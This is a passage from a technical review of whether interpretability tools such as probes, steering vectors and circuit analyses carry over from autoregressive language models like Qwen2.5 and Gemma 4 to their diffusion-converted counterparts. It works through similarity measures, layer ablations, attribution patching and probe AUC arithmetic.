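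$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y \rangle_F}{\lVert K_X \rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the corresponding length. CKA is high when inputs with similar activations in model A also have similar activations in model B. Rotating model A turns $X$ into $XR$, and since $(XR)(XR)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, CKA stays the same. This makes it useful for unrelated models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses it to compare 14 language models.

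The same property makes CKA a poor guide to direct transfer. In the earlier example, model B's activations were model A's rotated by 90 degrees. The CKA between them is exactly 1, but their cosine is 0 on every sentence, and model A's French probe fails on model B.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between neighbouring layers | two layers of one model | changes in length; a rotation of the whole model |
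| Cosine between models | the same layer and token in two models | changes in length |
| CKA | similarities among many inputs, in two models | a rotation, a uniform rescaling or a constant shift of either model |

Length can matter as well as direction. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that, in Qwen3 reasoning models, the distance hidden states travel is a much better indicator of correct answers than their change of direction.

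Cosine similarity can also be high for uninteresting reasons. If all of a model's activations share a large constant component, any two of them point in roughly the same direction. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports comparisons in layer 14 of Qwen2.5 where the raw cosine is high but falls to about zero after the shared component is removed. A few very large activation values can have the same effect, and *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found a peak of 13,248 in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for nearly any two words, even random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. The measure was usable only when the first position was left out.

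Suppose the second coordinate encodes language, and a probe classifies positive values as French and negative values as English. If a French sentence has the activation $(100, 2)$ in the source model and $(100, -2)$ in the converted one, the cosine similarity is 0.999, but the probe now classifies the sentence as English.

CKA has a related weakness, since the directions with the most variance dominate it. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) favours measures that check whether each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. It cites earlier work in which these measures supported the idea that language models converge on similar representations, while CKA and other global measures gave only limited support.

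### Layer profiles of Qwen2.5, Dream and LLaDA

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) provide the main comparison of profiles in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. They measured the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers in Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, averaging over tokens and over prompts from mathematics and coding benchmarks. For the diffusion models, they repeated the measurement at several denoising steps. They decided against CKA because it needs a batch of examples and can't describe a single token.

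In LLaDA, similarity stays above 0.95 almost everywhere from layer 1 to layer 13. From layer 14 on it is more uneven, with the lowest values in layers 24 to 31. This pattern changes little from one denoising step to the next. Qwen2.5 and Dream lack this early plateau, with bands of lower similarity appearing as early as layers 2 to 6 and continuing to the last layer. Their similarity profiles follow each other closely throughout. Goel and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive starting point still affects the representations after diffusion training.

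They also checked whether changes in length could explain the plateau. Apart from a few tokens with far longer activations, activations keep roughly the same length through the first 60 to 70% of the layers and then grow steeply. The plateau is therefore unlikely to come from activations growing so long that each layer's contribution is small by comparison.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) also found high similarity in LLaDA. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, they measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.930 between neighbouring layers, over ten GSM8K problems and 64 denoising steps. Similarity varied across layers in a similar way on two other arithmetic benchmarks and in LLaDA's base version. The biggest change came between the embedding and the first layer's output. They also computed CKA between LLaDA's layers and again found nearby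 layers more alike than distant ones.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the final layer's activations at consecutive denoising steps and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99. This is encouraging for using one probe or steering vector at several steps. But the average includes the prompt and the words already filled in, whose tokens don't change between steps, so activations at the blanks may be less similar than the average.

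Goel and colleagues also compared activations across tokens, taking the cosine similarity between positions $i$ and $i+1$ within the same layer. In LLaDA's first 16 layers, the similarity is consistently above 0.9, and in later layers it is lower and more variable. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the activation changes substantially from token to token at every depth. Goel and colleagues call this recency bias, meaning that the latest token dominates the representation, and describe LLaDA's early layers as more "global".

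Dream and LLaDA both fill in masked text, and identical mask tokens should make neighbouring activations more similar in both models. Masks alone therefore don't explain why only LLaDA has such high similarity. High similarity isn't enough to establish a "recency bias", either. Neighbouring activations can differ a lot even when both draw on the whole text, and a large shared component that carries no information about the text can make them nearly identical. Changing a distant word and measuring how much the activation changes would test recency more directly.

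### Removing layers

If a layer barely changes the activation, the model might work without it. To test this, Goel and colleagues skipped the layers in each model whose input and output were most similar, but never two in a row. The table gives each complete model's accuracy on GSM8K, then the share of that accuracy the model keeps when layers are skipped.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-Instruct | Dream base | Dream-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
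|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 79% | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 101% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

LLaDA keeps an average of 91.8% of its performance on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks when six of its 32 layers are skipped. Qwen2.5 keeps an average of only 43% when four of its 28 layers are skipped.

Goel and colleagues place Dream between the two and infer that diffusion training partly restructured it. The base version supports this, keeping 68% of its GSM8K score with four layers skipped. But the Qwen2.5 model in the comparison is instruction-tuned, so Dream-Instruct is the fairer match. With four layers skipped, Dream-Instruct keeps only 18% of its GSM8K score, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5, and it also keeps less on the other three benchmarks. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether conversion made the network more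 tolerant of missing layers. It is at least as consistent with Dream remaining about as fragile as its source model.

Similarity between layers explains only part of LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers. With six randomly chosen layers skipped, LLaDA keeps 77% of its GSM8K score, well above what Qwen2.5 keeps with four carefully chosen layers skipped. The choice of layers matters more on HumanEval, where LLaDA keeps 83% of its score with layers chosen by the similarity ranking and 36% with layers chosen at random. The tolerance also depends on how the model generates text. With six layers skipped, LLaDA keeps 94% of its GSM8K score, but only 68% with a caching scheme that reuses more of the earlier computation.

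"Redundancy", Goel and colleagues' term for the plateau, is probably too strong, because each early layer makes a small change that the model can do without, but removing several in a row does serious damage. When Zhong and colleagues removed LLaDA's first four blocks together, accuracy fell from 70% to 0, while removing blocks 15 to 18 left it at 30%. They used only ten problems, so the exact percentages mean little, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Much of the damage may come from losing the first block, since removing its attention alone hurt far more than removing attention elsewhere. Goel and colleagues also found that LLaDA with eight layers skipped keeps 94% of its GSM8K score if no two are neighbours, but 40% if the ranking used to choose them may pick neighbours.

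### Similar profiles without shared directions

The resemblance between Dream and Qwen2.5 is tempting evidence for direct transfer, but the measurement can't detect the kind of change that matters most. For any rotation $R$,

$$\cos\left(Rh^{(\ell)},\ Rh^{(\ell+1)}\right) = \cos\left(h^{(\ell)},\ h^{(\ell+1)}\right).$$

All of Goel and colleagues' results could hold whether or not Dream uses Qwen2.5's directions. A rotated copy of Qwen2.5, with the same outputs but different coordinates, would have the same layer profile, the same similarities between neighbouring tokens and the same loss of accuracy when layers are missing, yet Qwen2.5's probes and steering vectors would fail on it.

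The match between the profiles is weak evidence that Dream's representations drifted only modestly from Qwen2.5's. Dream started with Qwen2.5's directions, and diffusion training is unlikely to rotate the whole space while leaving everything else unchanged, so a thorough reorganisation would probably have changed the profile as well. However, the shared architecture could also produce the match. Dream and Qwen2.5 have the same number of layers, the same width and the same normalisation. A diffusion model with this design might develop a similar profile even from random weights, but the comparison doesn't include one.

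The contrast with LLaDA has a similar problem. Goel and colleagues attribute the plateau to the diffusion objective, but LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data, tokenizer and number of layers. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) notes that LLaMA-3-8B is closer to LLaDA in architecture, so measuring LLaMA-3-8B's profile would be an easy check. If it also had a plateau in its early layers, the objective would no longer be a good explanation.

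Models that differ in little besides the objective would be better still. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a pair of transformers trained on the same data with the same compute and hardware, and Nie and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models are another candidate. Even these pairs differ in attention pattern as well as objective, so either could cause a difference in profile.

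### Comparing a converted model with its source

Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026), in *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge*, measured the similarity between a converted model's representations and its source's directly. They converted Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They trained on 1 billion tokens, froze the experts and the embeddings, and included an alignment loss like Peng and colleagues'. They then ran the converted model and its source on the same 2,000 sequences of unmasked text, both with causal attention. Since the text and the attention were the same, any difference must have come from the changed weights.

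The cosine between the two residual streams averaged 0.967 (an angle of about 15 degrees), with a minimum of 0.946 (about 19 degrees). The French probe in the earlier example still classified both sentences correctly after a 20-degree turn, so drift of this size need not stop a probe from working. These figures are optimistic, however, because training explicitly rewarded a high cosine with the source model and the frozen experts kept reading and writing along the old directions. Dream's diffusion training had neither constraint and used 580 times as many tokens.

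The converted model also lost most of its ability to generate code, solving 6% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, compared with 89% for its source. It came much closer to its source on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scoring 45.4% against 55.4%. High cosine similarity apparently doesn't guarantee that a model still performs well, at least on long outputs. This may not matter for probes, which only read the activations, but steering depends on the model turning a changed activation into sensible text.

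Lu and colleagues found larger changes in the keys and values. They measured these changes by relative distance, meaning the length of the difference divided by the length of the original, and got averages of 0.33 for keys and 0.44 for values. They contrast this with a residual stream that kept its direction "to within a few degrees". Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. For two vectors of equal length,

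$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(h', h)},$$

so a cosine of 0.967 is a relative distance of about 0.26, and one of 0.946 is about 0.33. On the same scale, the residual stream moved less than the keys and values, but not dramatically less. The distances for keys and values also grow with depth, from 0.18 and 0.29 in the first layer to about 0.38 and 0.55 over the last twelve.

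An informal set of experiments compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on texts from a probe benchmark, measuring both cosine similarity and CKA. DiffusionGemma ran with causal and with bidirectional attention, which separates the effect of its new weights from that of the attention pattern.

DiffusionGemma's representations become less similar to Gemma 4's with depth, and both the continued training and the switch to bidirectional attention contribute. The experimenters describe the drop as "rather large", and their description implies that CKA falls along with cosine similarity. If so, a rotation can't fully explain the drop, because rotation doesn't change CKA, and the relations among the texts' representations must have changed too. The part of the drop due to the changed weights also reflects DiffusionGemma's reinforcement learning.

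Similarity can be expected to decline with depth in a transformer, because small differences in what each layer adds to the residual stream can accumulate. The effect of using bidirectional rather than causal attention also builds up over layers. The last token of a text can attend to every token in either mode, and the token embeddings are the same, so the first layer's output at that token is the same. But the first layer's outputs at earlier tokens change in bidirectional mode. From the second layer on, the last token attends to these changed activations, and each further layer can add to the difference.

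An ablation by Peng and colleagues suggests the same thing. They applied their alignment loss to only a third of the layers at a time and measured the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts. Aligning the lower third gave 25.0%, almost the same as the 24.9% without alignment. The middle third gave 31.1% and the upper third 31.7%, about as much as aligning all layers. Perhaps the lower layers stay close to the source model even without the alignment loss, though they may instead drift without harming performance.

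In the Gemma experiments, probes and steering vectors largely survived the conversion despite the drop in similarity. This is possible because average similarity depends on the whole activation, most of which is irrelevant to any given probe. Suppose a French sentence has the activation $(3, 0, 2)$ in the source model and $(0, 3, 2)$ in the converted one, and that the third coordinate encodes language. The cosine similarity is only 0.31, but a probe that reads the third coordinate gives a score of 2 in both models.

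No one seems to have published a direct comparison of Dream's and Qwen2.5's activations, though it would not be hard to do. The two models have the same width and tokenizer, and Dream still predicts each token from the position before it, so their activations can be compared position by position. An experimenter could run Dream on unmasked text with causal attention, then with full attention, and then with more and more of the tokens masked, to separate the effects of the weights, the attention and the masked tokens. Subtracting each model's average activation first would keep a shared offset from inflating the cosine similarity, but the experimenter should also report any difference between the two averages, because a probe's bias term depends on it.

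## Which computations are kept and which move

Two models can have similar activations and still use different parts of the network to solve a task. Kong and colleagues traced which components influence the answer in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, and in LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA. They conclude that converting a model to diffusion largely preserves its computation when the answer follows from the preceding text, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. Their depth measurements support this better than their overlap measurements.

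### How attribution patching works

Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching. In activation patching, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes it, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted input that differ in one targeted way, and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the corrupted input with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run, and measures how the output changes.

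The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version could make Mary the giver, which changes the answer to "John". If copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the answer back to "Mary", that activation carries information about who receives the toy.

Each such test needs its own pass through the model. Kong and colleagues studied edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. A component here is an MLP block or an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads and one MLP block, which gives more than 900,000 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

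Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$a_{u \to v} \approx \left(z_u^{\text{clean}} - z_u^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v},$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$, $x_v$ is the input of $v$, and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. If the output of $u$ differs by 2 along a direction in which $M$ rises by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. This is a straight-line estimate, so it can badly understate an effect where $M$ has flattened out. Kong and colleagues used a variant called EAP-IG, which reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The results are still estimates, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends exact patching to check the most promising candidates.

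For the diffusion models, the clean and corrupted inputs have masks in the same places and differ only in the visible text. The scores therefore measure the effect of the changed words, not of masking.

### The tasks and the comparison

Two of the four tasks are meant to be solvable from the preceding text. One is indirect object identification, the example with John and Mary. The other is Greater-Than, in which the model completes a text such as "The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year" with a plausible later year. The remaining two tasks are meant to require the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression with a given value, for instance 4, 6 and 8 into 6 × (8 − 4) = 24. In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase between two pieces of text.

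To justify this division, Kong and colleagues measured how much the text on the right reduces Dream's uncertainty about a token:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid \text{text before } t) - H(x_t \mid \text{all other text}).$$

The gap is about +0.42 for Countdown and +0.60 for semantic infilling, but −0.75 for indirect object identification and −0.80 for Greater-Than. The signs are the same for LLaDA. With correct probabilities, extra context can't increase uncertainty on average, so the negative values must partly reflect errors in the models' estimates. They are better read as a sign that context on the right doesn't help than as a measure of how strongly a task depends on context on the left.

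For each pair of models, the comparison uses traces of 500 examples that both models solve. This prevents failures from distorting the comparison but leaves out much of what Dream gained. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 solves 23.6% of the problems and Dream solves 47.7%, while 20.3% are solved by both. The comparison therefore draws on most of the problems Qwen2.5 can solve and fewer than half of those Dream can solve.

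They then kept the 1,000 edges with the largest scores in each model, roughly 0.1% of the total, and ranked components by the scores of their edges. They compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both sets together. If two sets of 1,000 edges share $s$ of them, then

$$J = \frac{s}{2000 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{2000\,J}{1 + J}.$$

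An overlap of 0.193 therefore means about 324 shared edges, and 0.008 means about 16. The bracketed counts in the table come from the same conversion, using sets of 100 components for the component overlaps. Mean depth is the average layer number weighted by attribution, with layers numbered from zero.

| Task | Pair | Edge overlap (shared edges) | Component overlap (shared components) | Mean depth, source → converted |
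|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.193 (324) | 0.105 (19) | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 (162) | 0.124 (22) | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.290 (450) | 0.515 (68) | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 (102) | 0.117 (21) | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.008 (16) | 0.093 (17) | 16.5 → 4.8 |
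| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 (62) | 0.081 (15) | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.225 (367) | 0.429 (60) | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 (35) | 0.124 (22) | 13.1 → 3.9 |

### Does the division into prefix and global tasks hold?

On Countdown, the mean depth in the Qwen2.5 pair shifts from about 60% of the way through the network to about 18%. Resampling the prompts gives a 95% interval of 11.1 to 12.2 layers for this shift, and the LLaMA-2 pair shifts by almost the same amount. Semantic infilling moves nine to ten layers earlier in both pairs, while indirect object identification moves two to three layers later.

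Greater-Than belongs to the prefix group but fits the pattern less well. Its mean depth moves 4.3 layers earlier in one pair and 5.6 in the other, which is a smaller shift than on the global tasks but too large to say that the computation stays in place.

Edge overlap supports the division even less. In the Qwen2.5 pair, semantic infilling shares more edges than indirect object identification, although their confidence intervals overlap. In the LLaMA-2 pair, infilling shares fewer edges, 35 compared with 162 for indirect object identification. The number of shared components doesn't separate the groups either. Dream shares 19 of its top 100 components with Qwen2.5 on indirect object identification and 17 on Countdown. Two random sets of 100 would share about 12.

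"Largely preserve" also overstates the overlap for the prefix tasks, since more than half of the strongest edges differ even in the best case, Greater-Than in Dream. Some of this difference may come from the cutoff, because an edge that falls from rank 950 to rank 1,050 counts as lost. Continued training would also change the ranking somewhat, even without a switch to diffusion. Training Qwen2.5 on the same data with its original next-token objective and measuring the overlap again would be a useful control.

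Answer length may explain the depth shifts just as well as the need for global context does. Kong and colleagues used one answer token for indirect object identification, two for Greater-Than, three or four for semantic infilling, and 12 or 13 for Countdown. The respective shifts are +2.9, −4.3, −9.9 and −11.7 layers for Dream, and +1.6, −5.6, −9.2 and −11.8 for DiffuLLaMA, where negative shifts are toward earlier layers. In both models, computation moves earlier as the number of blanks to fill grows. One possible reason is that early attention has to give identical mask tokens information about their surroundings. Kong and colleagues report that the depth pattern holds across inference budgets, but changing the number of steps doesn't change the length of the answer. A global task with a one-word answer, such as filling in a missing word that depends on the sentence's ending, would help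 to separate the two explanations.

### The strongest edges

The paper's appendix lists the 30 strongest edges of each model on two of the tasks. Comparing the lists gives the following numbers of shared edges:

| Pair | Indirect object | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / Dream | 3 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 20 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The LLaMA-2 pair fits the paper's account very well, but the Qwen2.5 pair contradicts it. On the task where Dream supposedly keeps the inherited computation, nearly all of Dream's strongest edges are new. Most of Qwen2.5's strongest edges on that task run from late components, mainly attention heads, directly to the output, whereas most of Dream's connect MLP blocks in the middle of the network.

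The Countdown count is also hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.008. If the two lists of top 1,000 edges share only 16 edges, and 12 of those are in both top 30s, then extending each list from 30 to 1,000 edges adds only four more shared edges. That is possible, but the lists and the overlap figures may also come from different runs.

If the lists are right, the mean depth of 4.8 is misleading, because none of Dream's strongest edges are near layer 5. Of its 30 strongest edges on Countdown, 14 involve layer 0, compared with two of Qwen2.5's. The other 16 all lie in layers 21 to 27 or run from there to the output, and ten of them also appear in Qwen2.5's list. Dream seems to have added a lot of computation at the very start while keeping part of Qwen2.5's output stage.

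### Removing the early components

An attribution score is an estimate of influence, so Kong and colleagues also tested the early layers directly. When they set the outputs of the highest-ranked attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 to zero, accuracy on Countdown fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. When they removed the same number of random dimensions or of components in layers 16 to 24, accuracy was still 89.4%.

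This is good evidence that the diffusion model needs those early components, but weak evidence that conversion moved the computation there. The appendix doesn't report the same ablation for the source model, Qwen2.5, and early layers are important in most transformers because later layers depend on them. If the ablation hurt Qwen2.5 just as much, it would not be evidence of a shift. The control also leaves out layers 25 to 27, which supply several of Dream's strongest edges.

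The starting accuracy is also puzzling. It is far above the full-set scores of Dream (47.7%) and DiffuLLaMA (32.2%), but it should be close to 100% if the ablation used only problems that both models solve. The description of the ablation doesn't specify which examples it used.

### Less specialised components

Kong and colleagues also examined what the 100 most influential components contribute to the output by multiplying each component's output by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. On indirect object identification, the highest-scoring tokens for many of Qwen2.5's late attention heads are first names, such as Christina, Jessica and Lisa. For two of Dream's influential MLP blocks, they include "Browser" and "Kremlin".

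Names make up 13.2% of the top ten tokens in Dream, compared with 7.9% in Qwen2.5, but they have less weight relative to other tokens after conversion. Within a component's top tokens, the ratio of a name's weight to that of other tokens falls from about 2.5 in Qwen2.5 to 1.4 in Dream, and from about 2.4 in LLaMA-2 to 1.05 in DiffuLLaMA. The evidence about names therefore seems to be spread over more components.

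The results on Greater-Than and infilling are less convincing as evidence of a general effect. On Greater-Than, the average gap between a component's two highest token scores falls from 3.11 in Qwen2.5 to 0.09 in Dream. In LLaMA-2 the gap is only 0.11 before conversion and 0.04 afterwards, so there was little specialisation to lose. The gap also grows with the length of a component's output vector, so part of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Dream could come from Dream's components producing shorter vectors, even if they point in the same directions.

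Automated labels for neurons in the first five layers support the same conclusion. On indirect object identification, LLaMA-2 had 2,821 neurons labelled "descriptive adjectives", while DiffuLLaMA's largest category had only 193. However, the labels seem unreliable, since the most common one for DiffuLLaMA on Countdown, an arithmetic task, was "synonyms for happiness or joy".

The loss of specialisation may matter less for probes and steering vectors than it seems, because these tools usually act on the residual stream rather than on single components. If one head used to write a vector $v$ and two heads now write $v/2$ each, the component analysis shows a large change, but a probe that reads the sum gives the same score. The change would be more likely to affect a tool attached to a single attention head.

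The set of active components is also fairly stable during generation. More than 70% of the selected components are the same from one denoising step to another, although the edges between them vary more.

### Where the models look up facts

Factual recall is a separate test, because the answer to "Lionel Messi plays for" depends on the text to its left. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored individual activations to see which recovered the right answer. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, restoring the MLP output at the last token of the name worked best in the early-to-middle layers. LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA and LLaDA also share an early site within the name. LLaDA was never trained autoregressively, so the site doesn't depend on that training.

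The site is less concentrated in the diffusion models. Among facts on which Dream and Qwen2.5 are equally confident, the peak effect in Dream is 41 to 72% of that in Qwen2.5. This result comes from exact interventions instead of gradient estimates, and it agrees with the finding that conversion spreads computation over more components.

Park and Jo then changed facts by rewriting MLP weights in four neighbouring layers. The best layers were 7–10 in Qwen2.5 and 4–7 in Dream, an apparent small shift towards the input, though editing worked over a wide range of layers in Dream. The layers where it worked best also matched the site of recall poorly (a rank correlation of 0.33). In LLaMA-3 and LLaDA, which aren't a converted pair, the difference was in the other direction, with the best layers at 1–4 in LLaMA-3 and 4–7 in LLaDA. Where a model does a computation is therefore only a rough guide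 to where an intervention will work.

Even at the same site, the activation may contain different information in a diffusion model. With causal attention, the activation at "Messi" can't depend on the later words "plays for". In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that LLaDA's first attention layer brings information from such words into the name's position. When they let the name's tokens attend only to the words that express the relation, the layer kept 84% of its effect on recall. A tool that reads the name at this position would also pick up how the question is worded.

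Dream has a similar burst of influential early attention at the name, which Guo and colleagues interpret as the same mechanism. But Dream may have inherited part of it from Qwen2.5, where Park and Jo also saw an early attention contribution. In Qwen2.5, that contribution can't involve words to the right. The 84% figure is for LLaDA, and repeating that test on Dream would show how much of its early attention is new.

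Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that diffusion training can extend a computation found in autoregressive models without moving it to different layers. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained matched autoregressive and diffusion transformers with one to three attention layers to study induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that followed. Both kinds of model need two layers for this. In the diffusion models, some first-layer heads collect the token to the left of a blank, others collect the token to the right, and second-layer heads use both to find the answer. When only the left context was visible, induction raised log-probability by 2.23 in the two-layer diffusion model and 3.46 in the autoregressive one. With both sides visible, the diffusion model's gain rose to 4.39. An autoregressive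 model converted to diffusion might likewise keep its left-context heads and add others for the right, but models with at most three layers can't show a shift of eleven layers.

### Reading a tool at the wrong depth

If conversion moves a computation to a different layer, a tool fitted at one layer of the source model may be applied at the wrong depth in the converted model, even if its direction still means the same thing. The size of the mismatch would depend on the task. A layer that works for tracking names in Qwen2.5 might be slightly too early in Dream, while a layer that works for arithmetic planning might be much too late. This is an inference from the circuit results, since Kong and colleagues did not transfer any probes or steering vectors.

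Moving a computation to a different layer should affect probes and steering vectors differently. Suppose Qwen2.5 computes a property in layer 16 and Dream computes it in layer 5. A probe at layer 16 can still succeed in Dream, unless the layers in between have erased the information. A steering vector added at layer 16 may come after the layers that use the property. If the computation moves later instead, the probe is more likely to fail than the steering vector, because it may read the activation before the information is there.

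Qwen2.5 and Dream have closely matching layer profiles, but a particular direction may still sit at a different layer in Dream, because the profiles average over everything the activations contain. A failed transfer at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the direction has been lost. An experimenter should first try the unchanged tool at several layers of the converted model, choosing the layer on examples kept separate from the test set.

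## Linear probes and lenses

The best evidence for reusing probes on a converted model comes from DiffusionGemma. The informal experiments that compared its activations with Gemma 4's also applied Gemma 4's probes to it without refitting, and the probes kept most of their performance. But the test used complete texts and a measure that doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so it doesn't show how well the probes would monitor half-written text.

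### Gemma 4's probes on DiffusionGemma

The experimenters used 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, from SAE-Probes, a benchmark of labelled texts. For each concept, they fitted a logistic regression to Gemma 4's residual stream at the last token of the text. Most concepts had up to 1,024 training examples, with 256 more held out. They picked the layer with the highest held-out AUC, then applied that layer's probe to DiffusionGemma.

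AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The experimenters ran DiffusionGemma once with causal attention and once with bidirectional attention, and the probe always read the last token. They conclude from the mean AUC over the 56 concepts that the probes largely transfer.

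Transfer to the bidirectional mode is the more surprising half of the result, because the attention pattern changes and the one-position shift apparently disappears. A probe that still works under those conditions probably relies on something more general than the model's computation for predicting the next word.

The experimenters also trained probes on DiffusionGemma's own activations. Probes trained and applied in bidirectional mode had a somewhat higher AUC than Gemma 4's. Bidirectional attention may separate the concepts better, but the experimenters note that DiffusionGemma's longer training could also explain the difference. Testing DiffusionGemma in causal mode would help distinguish these explanations, because it has the same extra training but uses Gemma 4's attention pattern. If probes trained and applied in causal mode match the bidirectional ones, the training is the more likely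 cause. If they only match Gemma 4's, the cause is more likely to be bidirectional attention.

The comparison tests probes from each source on each target, but the experimenters draw no separate conclusion about using DiffusionGemma probes on Gemma 4. This transfer matters less in practice, because people want to reuse the probes they already have for the autoregressive model, but it would still be a useful diagnostic. If probes transferred well from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma but poorly in reverse, that would suggest DiffusionGemma had kept the old directions and added new ones that its own probes use.

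Choosing the layer by held-out AUC slightly inflates its score on Gemma 4 if the same 256 texts also produce the final scores, because the layer was chosen partly by chance. The effect can't be large, since the standard error for an AUC of 0.90 on 256 evenly split texts is about 0.02. It would also tend to make transfer look slightly worse than it is, because some of the inflation disappears when the activations change.

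The mean over 56 concepts can hide failures on a few of them. If 52 concepts have an AUC of 0.95 and the other four drop to 0.5, the mean is still 0.92. Anyone reusing a particular probe needs the result for that probe's concept.

### One direction among thousands

The probes can hold up while the two models' activations grow less similar, because a probe only responds to change along its own direction. To see how much protection this gives, write the converted model's activation as $h + \delta$, where $h$ is the source model's activation and $\delta$ is everything that conversion changed. The probe's score then changes by

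$$w \cdot (h + \delta) - w \cdot h = w \cdot \delta.$$

If $w$ has length 1 and $\delta$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the typical size of $w \cdot \delta$ is only $\lVert \delta \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.

If an activation has length 100 in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and $\delta$ is perpendicular to it and just as long, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.71, a large change by the standards of the earlier comparisons. The typical change along the probe's direction is only $100/64 \approx 1.6$. If positive texts score around +5 and negative ones around −5, with a standard deviation of 1, hardly any text crosses the probe's decision boundary.

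For a more weakly encoded concept, with class means of +1 and −1 and the same spread, adding the change as independent noise lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.78. Strongly encoded concepts should therefore survive conversion better than weakly encoded ones. One could test this across the 56 concepts.

Fine-tuning is less likely to change directions that later layers still depend on, so probes for those directions should keep working better than the calculation based on random changes predicts. This doesn't apply to concepts that the model represents but rarely uses.

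### AUC and the old threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a constant to every score leaves the difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ alone, and therefore leaves the AUC alone.

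Suppose the means are +1 and −1, both standard deviations are 1, and the probe classifies a text as positive if its score is above 0. Now suppose conversion raises every score by 3.

| | Source model | Converted model, scores raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Positives detected | 84% | over 99.9% |
| False positives | 16% | 98% |
| Accuracy on balanced data | 84% | 51% |

A monitor with this probe would flag nearly everything. The mean AUCs on DiffusionGemma can't rule out a shift like this. The experimenters show one positive and one negative test text for the clickbait concept, and each text gets nearly the same score from Gemma 4's probe on both models. This is mildly reassuring about the threshold, but it covers only two texts for one of the 56 concepts.

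A constant shift in probe scores is easy to correct. The researcher can run the same few hundred unlabelled texts through both models and subtract the difference between the two mean scores. This changes only the offset $b$, not the direction $w$, and takes far less work than collecting labels and fitting a new probe. Whether this counts as direct transfer depends on how the term is defined, but a constant shift doesn't affect AUC, so reporting AUC in effect assumes that someone will make the correction.

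### What a clean-text probe would face during denoising

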